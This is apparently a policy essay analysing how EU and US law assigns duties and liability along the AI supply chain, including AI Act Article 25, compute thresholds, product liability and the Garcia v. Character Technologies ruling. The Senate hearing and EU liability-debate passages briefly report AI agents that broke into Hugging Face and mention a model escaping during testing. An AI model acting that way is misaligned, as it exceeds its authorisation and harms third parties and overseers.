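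A company can meet much of the European and Californian law with one set of procedures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample plan from a group that tests advanced models, draws on both SB 53 and the EU code. But neither state law would do much about a wrong dose, because one poisoned patient does not legally count as a catastrophe. Supporters of developer duties have so far persuaded legislators mostly about rare disasters, and these laws largely omit ordinary faults that spread through many applications.

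Some US senators want developers to pay for harm as well as disclose risks. On 30 September 2026, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents and how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). OpenAI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thinks AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

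He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Including developers partly solves the problem of operators who can't pay, and criminal penalties can deter even people with no money to lose.

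The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Both bills face the same January deadline as the other pending proposals.

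### Researchers inside and outside a laboratory

Under the EU's rules for models, a component researcher's position depends almost entirely on who employs them. The company bears the duties as the model's provider, and an employee who designs optimizers there works under the procedures it adopts to meet them.

For systemic-risk models, Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing the risk within the company. The executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, must manage it, and they assign narrower responsibilities to managers below them, such as those in charge of particular research fields. The leader of a laboratory's optimizer team could therefore be accountable within the company for risks from the team's work. A different executive, who doesn't run research or products, must monitor how the risk is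 managed. A board committee oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that it works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code leaves companies considerable freedom over how to do this. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission published a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarification. Companies that haven't signed the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

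The university group that published the attention method has no duties under these rules. An attention method is not a model, since it has no trained weights and can't perform any task by itself. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and the group's work is usually finished by then. The group would still have no duties if it trained small models to test a component. Testing an optimizer on a model with a billion parameters and 25 billion tokens would use 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/600 of the figure for a general-purpose model. The Act also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. If the group trained a large general-purpose model and supplied it commercially, it would have the same duties as any other provider.

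Supporters of developer duties can argue that regulating the inventors of a method as well would mostly duplicate work, because the company that uses the method must examine the resulting model anyway. For example, a test of a model's dosing advice can catch a wrong figure caused by faulty attention code even if the testers don't know where the fault is.

But the developer's tests can miss faults that appear only later, such as the errors that Gu and colleagues studied in software for running finished models. If the chatbot company runs the model on different software from the developer's, and that software has a bug in its attention code, the developer's tests may not reveal it. The law would then place duties on the developer, whose model was sound, but not on the people who wrote the faulty code.

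### A better optimizer and a fixed threshold

Component research can also change which models the rules cover. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the EU presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Then a university group publishes a new optimizer that reaches the same result with 40% less compute. The next developer that wants a model with these abilities needs only

1.5 × 10²⁵ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

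The model is now below the threshold but keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones. The same would happen to every model that used to need between 10²⁵ and about 1.67 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second improvement of the same size would raise the upper figure to about 2.8 × 10²⁵. The inventors of the optimizer have no duty to tell anyone, and they may not know that they have changed who must run safety tests.

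The Commission's counting rules leave further gaps. Compute spent on research into more efficient training methods doesn't count towards a model's total, even if the developer did the research. When a small model is trained on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total either. The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by 30%, so a model reported at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

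One reply is that developers tend to use such savings to train better models. A company that kept its budget of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use the new optimizer to train a model that would previously have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and still be over the threshold. This reply is plausible for companies competing to have the best model, but it doesn't apply to a smaller company that could never afford the original training run and can now train an equally capable model without triggering the safety duties.

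A better reply is that the Act uses compute only as a proxy for capability. The legal test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. *Annex XIII* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) lists criteria for the decision, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. It also lists benchmark results and the number of users, and a better optimizer wouldn't make either of these harder to observe.

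However, designation is slower than an automatic threshold. A provider currently has no duty to notify the Commission about a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so officials have to discover it some other way. A provider designated on these criteria takes on the safety duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. The Commission also depends heavily on what companies report. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several advocacy groups and researchers asked the EU to build its capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

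The Commission can also change the threshold, and *Article 51* mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. To keep covering models with the same abilities once developers adopt the new optimizer, it would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But there is also pressure to raise it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety code warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, far more than the handful of most advanced models that the Act is meant to cover. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

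The two pressures come from different aims. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to cover only the leading models, it should rise as those models grow, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may no longer be one of them. No single compute figure can serve both aims for long. The drafters suggested that the Commission look at thresholds based on other factors, including what models can do. That would deal with the optimizer problem directly, but someone would have to test models below the current threshold to find out which ones need closer attention.

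The problem is harder to fix in the United States. A 40% saving in training compute would take a model from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and out of SB 53's definition of a frontier model. California has no power like the Commission's to designate individual models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

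## The case for dividing duties by role, as in the EU AI Act

Compute thresholds help regulators find the largest models, but they don't affect whether a clinic keeps its pharmacist. Another approach gives each party the duties its role allows it to carry out. In the wrong-dose case, the clinic would supervise the chatbot, the company that built it would test it for its intended patients, and the model developer would explain the model's known weaknesses. The EU AI Act broadly takes this approach for high-risk AI systems. Article 25 covers the harder cases, in which a party changes role or depends on someone else's work.

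### Who supports the principle, and why

BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that duties should differ by role because developers, integrators and deployers know and can do different things. It counts makers of complete AI systems, as well as makers of models, as developers. A developer knows how it trained the model, but usually not what other companies do with it. An integrator knows what it changed. A deployer can review the answers, hear complaints and decide where a person should check the output, but it knows little about the training. BSA compares this with privacy law, which has separate rules for companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that only process the data for them.

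BSA expects consumers to benefit because each duty would fall on the company best placed to deal with the risk. But the first reason it gives is that companies shouldn't have obligations for things outside their control, which matters to its members.

BSA uses roles to limit what each company owes, whereas the Act uses them to bring in companies that might otherwise owe nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that companies that supply tools and components have an important role to play for the provider of a high-risk system, and should give it information and help.

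The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of AI on society, published Brown's paper on AI supply chains. Brown urged policymakers to assign distinct responsibilities to the appropriate party in each chain, and to take into account that some parties have far fewer resources than others.

BSA is right that a developer can't supervise a clinic, but what a company knows depends partly on what it tries to find out. A developer that sells access to its model could ask customers what they are building, and a rule that excuses it for not knowing gives it a reason not to ask. BSA's scheme also doesn't obviously cover people who write attention code, since they don't produce, integrate or deploy an AI system.

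### One provider for each high-risk system

The Act makes the provider answerable for the whole of a high-risk system and gives most other parties narrower duties. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists the main requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system. Suppliers mostly have to help the provider comply.

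A system can be high-risk because it has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as the one on medical devices. A chatbot sold to tell patients how much medicine to take would probably qualify, and the company that sells it under its own name would be the provider. If the underlying model was bad at dosing, the company couldn't escape its duties by blaming the model developer.

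This arrangement is close to the application rules that Ng supports, but the Act also gives the chatbot company legal grounds to demand help from suppliers, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on its bargaining power.

### How a clinic can become the provider

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's online text with the amendments of July 2026, lists three events that make a distributor, importer, deployer or other party the provider of a high-risk system. One is rebranding, so the clinic becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the chatbot, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.

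A substantial modification has the same effect if the system is already high-risk and remains so. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or change the purpose that the assessment covered. Suppose the clinic connects the chatbot to patient records so that it can adjust doses for kidney disease, which the chatbot company never planned for. The clinic would probably become the provider and need a new assessment. General EU product guidance suggests that the clinic wouldn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

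Planned changes don't require a new assessment, even in a system that keeps learning after its release, as long as the system stays within limits that the provider set at the start. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work but allows more updates without a new assessment.

The careless clinic in the wrong-dose case is harder to classify. It offered an adults-only chatbot to the parents of sick children but did not change the software. The definition refers to a change to the system, so the clinic is probably still a deployer that ignored the instructions it was given. It would be more likely to count as the provider if it had rewritten the chatbot's standing instructions to cover children.

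The remaining event is a change of purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant as a medication adviser becomes the provider, even if it changes no code. The chatbot company's fine-tuning fell far short of the one-third threshold for becoming a model provider, but a page of instructions could be enough to make it the provider of a high-risk system.

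The rule is less clear when a purpose changes gradually. Schnurr gives the example of a company that buys a general assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise and compare job applications. A hospital's nurses might also start asking a general assistant about doses. If such use counts as changing the assistant's purpose, many employers will become providers without deciding to. If it doesn't, a hospital could rely on an untested dosing tool as long as nobody officially called it one. AI agents make this harder, because an agent might enter a high-risk field as one step in a larger task. Schnurr thinks the rule fits such cases badly, since it depends on somebody having chosen the new purpose.

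The rules also have trouble with changes to one product that affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the scores to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. The first vendor updates its scoring system on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and the scores for elderly patients improve. But the second vendor tested its system on the old scores, so the system's advice may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should have checked that the two systems still worked together.

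### Handing over a system, and refusing to

When one of the three events happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider by supplying necessary information and reasonable technical access.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, specifies what this help includes, where relevant. The original provider must make available enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for purposes such as testing. This partly addresses a complaint in Schnurr, published a month before the amendment was adopted, that the extent of the help remained undetermined.

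Suppose the medication chatbot began as another company's general assistant. If the assistant's provider knows it confuses adult and child doses, the provider has to disclose this, but if it has never tested the assistant on doses, it has no known failure to disclose. Access for testing is therefore at least as valuable as disclosure, because it lets the chatbot company look for faults the provider missed. The provider can still protect its trade secrets, which may limit how much access it gives.

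The original provider might not know that its duties have begun. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a provider with thousands of customers can't easily monitor what they all do.

The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do this by forbidding medical uses in its terms. If the chatbot company ignored the ban, it would still become the provider, but it would have no right to the documentation under this rule. An honest ban is useful because the chatbot company then knows to look for another supplier before any patient is at risk. But a supplier could also put the ban in its standard terms while its sales staff tried to sell the system to hospitals. Schnurr asks where such a statement has to appear, and whether the supplier must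 back it up with technical safeguards.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

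The wording is broad enough to include attention code. An optimizer might count too, since Recital 88 mentions parts used for training as well as parts built into the final software. But while the supplier must help the provider comply, it does not have to do its own assessment of the chatbot or guarantee that patients will get the right dose.

The Act makes an exception for anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Developers of general-purpose AI models can't use this exception, even if their models are free to download. The Act's *Recital 89* encourages developers of free components to document them anyway, for example with model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset.

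The Commission's AI Office may also write voluntary standard terms for these contracts, but the Act doesn't require it to. If the office writes them, it must consider the needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge. Good standard terms would especially help small chatbot companies that can't afford to negotiate with every supplier.

### The attention code, free and for sale

Suppose the university group releases its attention code under a free licence, and the chatbot company downloads it to run the model. The group has no duties under Article 25(4), even if the code contains the silent error that leads to the wrong dose. It doesn't have to sign an agreement, answer questions or warn anyone. If it documents its work, as the Act encourages, a list of the chips it tested the code on and a comparison with slower, trusted code would probably be more useful than a model card.

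The chatbot company's duties stay the same. It must make sure the complete system is accurate enough, so it has to test the code's effect on the answers or use something else. Supporters of the exception can argue that this is reasonable because the company chose the free code and earns money from the product. The group might stop publishing if it had to find all its users and sign an agreement with each one.

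If the group sells the same code to the chatbot company for its medication chatbot, the exception no longer applies, and the two parties need a written agreement. The group still wouldn't have to understand medicine, but the agreement might require it to share its test results, list the chips on which the code is unreliable, and send a warning and a corrected version when it finds an error.

Selling technical support for free code can also remove the exception. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103* treats a component as monetised if its supplier charges for related support or other services, except in transactions between very small businesses. Posting the code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as monetising it. If a group has one paying support customer and 10,000 users who pay nothing, the recital doesn't settle whether the group would owe help only to the customer or to the other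 users as well.

Basing safety duties on payment is defensible, because a seller has a customer it can warn and income to pay for testing. But payment is a poor guide to danger, since the free version of the code may have the same bug as the paid one and reach far more patients.

The group might instead sell the code to the model developer, who uses it to train the general model. The chatbot company, which has never heard of the group, licenses the model. Article 25(4) requires an agreement between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, but the group's only contract is with the model developer. One could read the article as requiring the group and the chatbot company to find each other and make an agreement, or as not covering the group.

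### Rules that do not apply yet

The amended text of Article 25 has been in force since 27 July 2026, but companies don't have to follow it yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main high-risk rules, including this article, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the medication chatbot.

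The delay happened mainly because companies lacked the standards, guidance and national authorities they needed. According to the European Parliament, the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

Two other rules could reduce the effect of Article 25 on the chatbot. Under the first, a type of system lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the company launched the chatbot in July 2028 and did not change its design, the duties might not apply for years. Few AI products stay the same for that long, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant. The second rule requires the Commission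 to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already provide equal or better protection. It can then limit some of the Act's duties for those products, including those in Article 25.

The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, both listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It said it would develop several such guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In June 2026 it was consulting on a different set of draft guidelines, on which systems are high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The value-chain guidelines were still forthcoming when CERRE published its papers that month.

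### Suppliers who never meet

The group that sold its code to the model developer illustrates a general problem. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion paper for CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues that Article 25(4) foresees agreements between pairs of parties, but that many suppliers have no dealings with the provider of the high-risk system. The provider may not know who these suppliers are, and they may not know that their work is part of a medical product.

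Companies would also need many direct agreements. If 200 chatbot companies use one model with 30 paid component suppliers, each chatbot company would need 31 agreements, for a total of 6,200. If each company dealt only with the model developer, which dealt with its own suppliers, there would be 230.

Agents create a further difficulty because they may choose an outside service, such as a search engine, during a task, before anyone could have signed an agreement with its provider. The open-source exception usually won't apply either, because a web service can be free to use without having an open-source licence.

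Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain one link at a time. The chatbot company would make an agreement with the model developer, who would get any necessary information about the attention code from the university group. Recital 88 gives this reading some support by referring to parts that the provider itself incorporates into the system. But the Act has few rules on what suppliers owe one another further up the chain, so those links would depend on ordinary contracts. Schnurr would like official guidance on how far the duties should pass along the chain.

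Schnurr would also limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could state that they exclude high-risk uses, but this wouldn't protect a supplier that had such a contract and knew about and accepted the use. A company therefore couldn't avoid the duties by forbidding medical use in its terms while its sales staff sought business from hospitals. Without such limits, Schnurr fears, duties meant for high-risk systems could spread through the whole market for digital services, and suppliers might refuse to serve medical companies.

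Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although they bear no responsibility for the papers' content. A rule that spares suppliers without a direct contract would be convenient for large firms whose software ends up in other companies' products. But passing information link by link creates work for companies in the middle of the chain. Microsoft is often one of them, as when it builds its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models.

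The proposal is much more practical than thousands of separate agreements. But it doesn't help with free code, because the university group has no contract with the companies that download it. Warnings can also get lost on the way. Schnurr wants suppliers to send some information without waiting for a request. This is important for silent errors, because the chatbot company wouldn't know what to ask. A supplier can do this only if it knows whom to contact. Information should also travel upstream, so that the group learns about a wrong dose that its code may have caused.

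Contracts may be least reliable after an incident. The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them, but its suppliers have to help only to the extent that Article 25(4) covers such help. Schnurr accepts that voluntary cooperation can break down at that stage and that weaker parties may not get fair terms, and suggests that some cases may need mechanisms beyond contracts. After a death, each company may also fear a lawsuit and be reluctant to admit what it knew.

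Even a supplier with a direct contract wouldn't have to answer every question. In Schnurr's view, the provider should request only information needed for a specific duty under the Act, and should be able to ask for more when a part has more influence on the system's risks. A firm that supplied the chatbot's dosing data might have to explain where the data came from, how the firm checked them and which patients they leave out. The university group might only have to provide its accuracy tests, known errors and updates, because it can't say anything useful about how the chatbot treats children with kidney disease.

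Schnurr admits that influence on risk may be hard to measure, as with attention code. When the code works, it has little effect on which dose the chatbot recommends, but a silent error in it could affect every answer. Measuring influence by the code's normal operation would therefore let the group answer very few questions, while measuring it by the worst plausible failure would justify asking the group for much more.

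## The case for liability that follows the defective part

A court judges a failure that has already happened, so it doesn't have to predict how much attention code might influence a chatbot. Under product liability, the maker of a defective part pays for the harm the part causes, and a supplier who helped build a sound part into a defective product pays for the harm the product causes. No one pays simply because of their position in the stack. In the wrong-dose case, the university group might have to pay for an error in its attention code, but not for a model that had learned dosing badly.

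Supporters can argue that liability for defects suits general components better than a preventive duty does. The research group only has to write code that computes attention correctly, whatever people later use it for, and it has a reason to check the code because it would have to pay for errors. Because liability for defective products is usually strict, the patient doesn't have to show that the researchers were careless. But compensation comes only after the injury, and somebody has to find out which part failed.

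Lawyers developed these rules for physical parts such as tyres and brakes. The EU has rewritten its version to cover software, while American courts are still deciding how far the older rules apply to software.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first puts to use there, from 9 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the start date, which was originally a day later.) A chatbot launched before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 law, although a later update that substantially changes it would probably make it a new product.

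Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New product liability law"), told German readers to expect the new rules for apps, software and AI systems on 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"), reported that the Austrian government still hadn't sent parliament a bill on 4 December. Until Austria passes a law, an injured Austrian generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

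The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm the behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company behind a medication chatbot can't escape liability by telling patients that any dose might be wrong.

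The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. They normally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### When the maker of a part has to pay

A component is anything, tangible or intangible, that someone builds into a product or connects to it, including raw materials and digital services that the product needs to work. Both the attention code that runs inside a chatbot and the model easily fit this definition.

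An optimizer is a harder case because a finished chatbot doesn't run one. The optimizer's maker could argue that it never became part of the chatbot. But the optimizer is software, and therefore a product in its own right, so a patient might claim that a defect in it caused the harm directly.

The maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, it makes the whole product defective, and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable as well. If a clinic added a dosing plug-in that the chatbot company had never approved, the last condition would not be met, but the patient could still sue the plug-in's maker because the plug-in is itself a product.

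When several companies are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court sets damages at €300,000 for harm caused by an error in attention code that the chatbot company bought. The patient could claim all of it from the chatbot company, which could then try to recover the money from the supplier under national law (known as recourse). Neither company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the patient.

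EU law makes an exception for small software firms, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Such a firm can get its customer to agree in advance not to seek recourse against it. A university spin-off that sold attention code could therefore protect itself from recourse claims by the chatbot company, but the patient could still sue the spin-off directly.

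Component makers also have their own defence. They escape liability if they prove that the product's defect comes from its overall design or from instructions the manufacturer gave them. Suppose the group sells a fast but imprecise version of its code, labelled for previewing images, and the chatbot company uses it to work out doses. The group could blame the chatbot's design. It could also use this defence if the chatbot company had told it to round the numbers more coarsely to save money.

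Two general defences would help the group less. The first protects a company only if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, so the company's own ignorance isn't enough. This defence would often fail, because a comparison with slower, trusted code would expose many silent errors. The second protects a company if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was its own software update, or its failure to supply a safety update, while the product was still within its control.

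### Papers, source code and free software

A published attention method usually starts as a paper, and a paper is not a product under the directive. Recital 13 excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

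Source code is not easy to distinguish from software, because programmers often distribute attention code as text that the user's own computer turns into a running program. A sensible reading is that code printed in a paper for people to study is information, while a library that customers install and run is software, since the same recital refers to damage that software can cause through its execution. Courts will have to confirm this reading.

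The chatbot company would probably fail if it argued that a wrong dose is bad advice, like the newspaper's, because the directive's recitals name AI systems as products and the chatbot generated the dose by running. But the directive has no specific rule about a chatbot's answers.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the AI Act, posting code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. The university group would therefore normally owe nothing under the directive for free code. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for the code's defects, so the patient can still sue that company.

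Free software can be commercial, however. The directive covers products that businesses give away in the course of a commercial activity, and most software that people get in exchange for their personal data. Under the recitals, free software from non-profit organisations is presumed to be non-commercial, but there is no such presumption for companies. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption would cover code that a university and a chip company wrote together. NVIDIA employees, for example, helped write FlashAttention-4, and faster attention makes NVIDIA's chips more useful.

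### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new directive covers defective products. The European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for harm caused by somebody's fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, unless the defendant proved otherwise, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Those powers might have helped a parent sue the clinic that skipped the pharmacist's check.

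The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October. Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

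Some in Parliament were dissatisfied with this. A study Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a special strict-liability law for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Axel Voss, a German conservative, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to revive the fault-based proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

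The dispute returned in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members saw a gap in the law, which did not fully protect the public or European businesses when large AI companies ran risky experiments. Benifei complained that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims.

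Parliament debated the question on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and pointed out that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some of the same issues. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

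From 9 December, a chatbot's maker will be strictly liable in much the same way as a charger's, which weakens the charger comparison. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The product rules compensate only people, so a company such as Hugging Face can't claim under them, and it is doubtful that they would cover an unreleased model that escapes during a test. A revived law could close these gaps and help people sue careless clinics, but it would change little for researchers who write attention code.

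### The American rule for component parts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a nonbinding summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under Section 5, businesses that sell or distribute components are liable in two situations.

A component supplier is liable in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The second can apply even if the component itself is sound. According to the official commentary, a supplier doesn't substantially participate merely by building a part to the buyer's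 specification or giving technical advice about it.

Outside these situations, the supplier of a sound part isn't responsible for what other companies build with it. Otherwise the supplier would have to study every customer's product, which is close to Ng's worry about electric motors.

The commentary applies the same reasoning to raw materials. Basic materials such as sand and gravel can't have a defective design, so a manufacturer that uses them for something unsuitable is responsible for that choice. A contaminated batch can still be defective. These rules did not stop some suppliers of medical implant materials from leaving the market for fear of lawsuits. An attention formula is like sand because it has no particular use, and an error in the code is like contamination. But unlike sand, the method was designed by people, and a court could examine the group's choice of how it trades precision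 for speed.

Under another rule, a supplier doesn't have to warn an expert buyer, or the buyer's customers, that a component is unsuitable for a special purpose the buyer has chosen. A model developer could use this rule against a chatbot company that employs machine-learning engineers and pharmacists. But the rule is a poor fit for a small firm that knows far less about the model than the developer does, and it doesn't excuse a supplier who hides a fault in the component itself.

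### What Google supplied to Character.AI

The fullest application of section 5 to a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the companion app Character.AI. She sued the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed the language model LaMDA.

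On 21 May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage, American courts assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they could support a claim. The order therefore contains no findings about what Google did.

Google argued that the complaint didn't identify any Google part inside Character.AI. The court considered two readings of the complaint. If Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. The court relied on an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied the labels of brand-name drugs. The brand-name companies had not become component suppliers just because others chose to use identical labels.

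But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google. She said Google had also supplied cloud computing and specialised chips, without which the product would not exist. The court held that such considerable involvement, if it occurred, could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app. It contrasted this with a case in which a company's collaboration with a carmaker on the design of car seats was not enough.

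Garcia also had to connect the component to the harm. She alleged that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and led her son to read too much into its words. The court found this sufficient to state a claim against Google as a component maker.

The first half of this reasoning favors component researchers. A group that publishes an attention method is in much the same position as Google was with its public technology, and doesn't become a supplier merely because a company copies the idea. The order doesn't settle whether a group that releases working code is a supplier, since a company that installs the code is using something the group made.

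The second half is less convincing where it relies on computing power. An app also needs electricity, but the power company doesn't help design it. The court gave a better reason in a separate part of the order, on whether Google had knowingly assisted wrongdoing. It noted that the services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Tailoring a service to a customer is better evidence of helping with the design than supplying something the customer needs. A component researcher would risk liability by spending months adapting attention code to one company's chatbot.

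Shazeer's part in the case shows the same difference. He co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, but Garcia sued him as a founder of Character Technologies, and none of the claims against him in the order rest on the paper. She alleged that he and De Freitas had personally written much of the app's model, controlled the company, and set it up to get around Google's safety rules. The court postponed deciding whether it had jurisdiction over the founders and let Garcia gather evidence on that question.

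The court also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas and information as products, and they disagree about online platforms. The judge followed a Florida case in which the court treated the Lyft app as a product, after a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A wrong dose is hard to classify under this test because the harm comes from a sentence. A patient would have a stronger claim about the faulty code or the lack of a dose checker.

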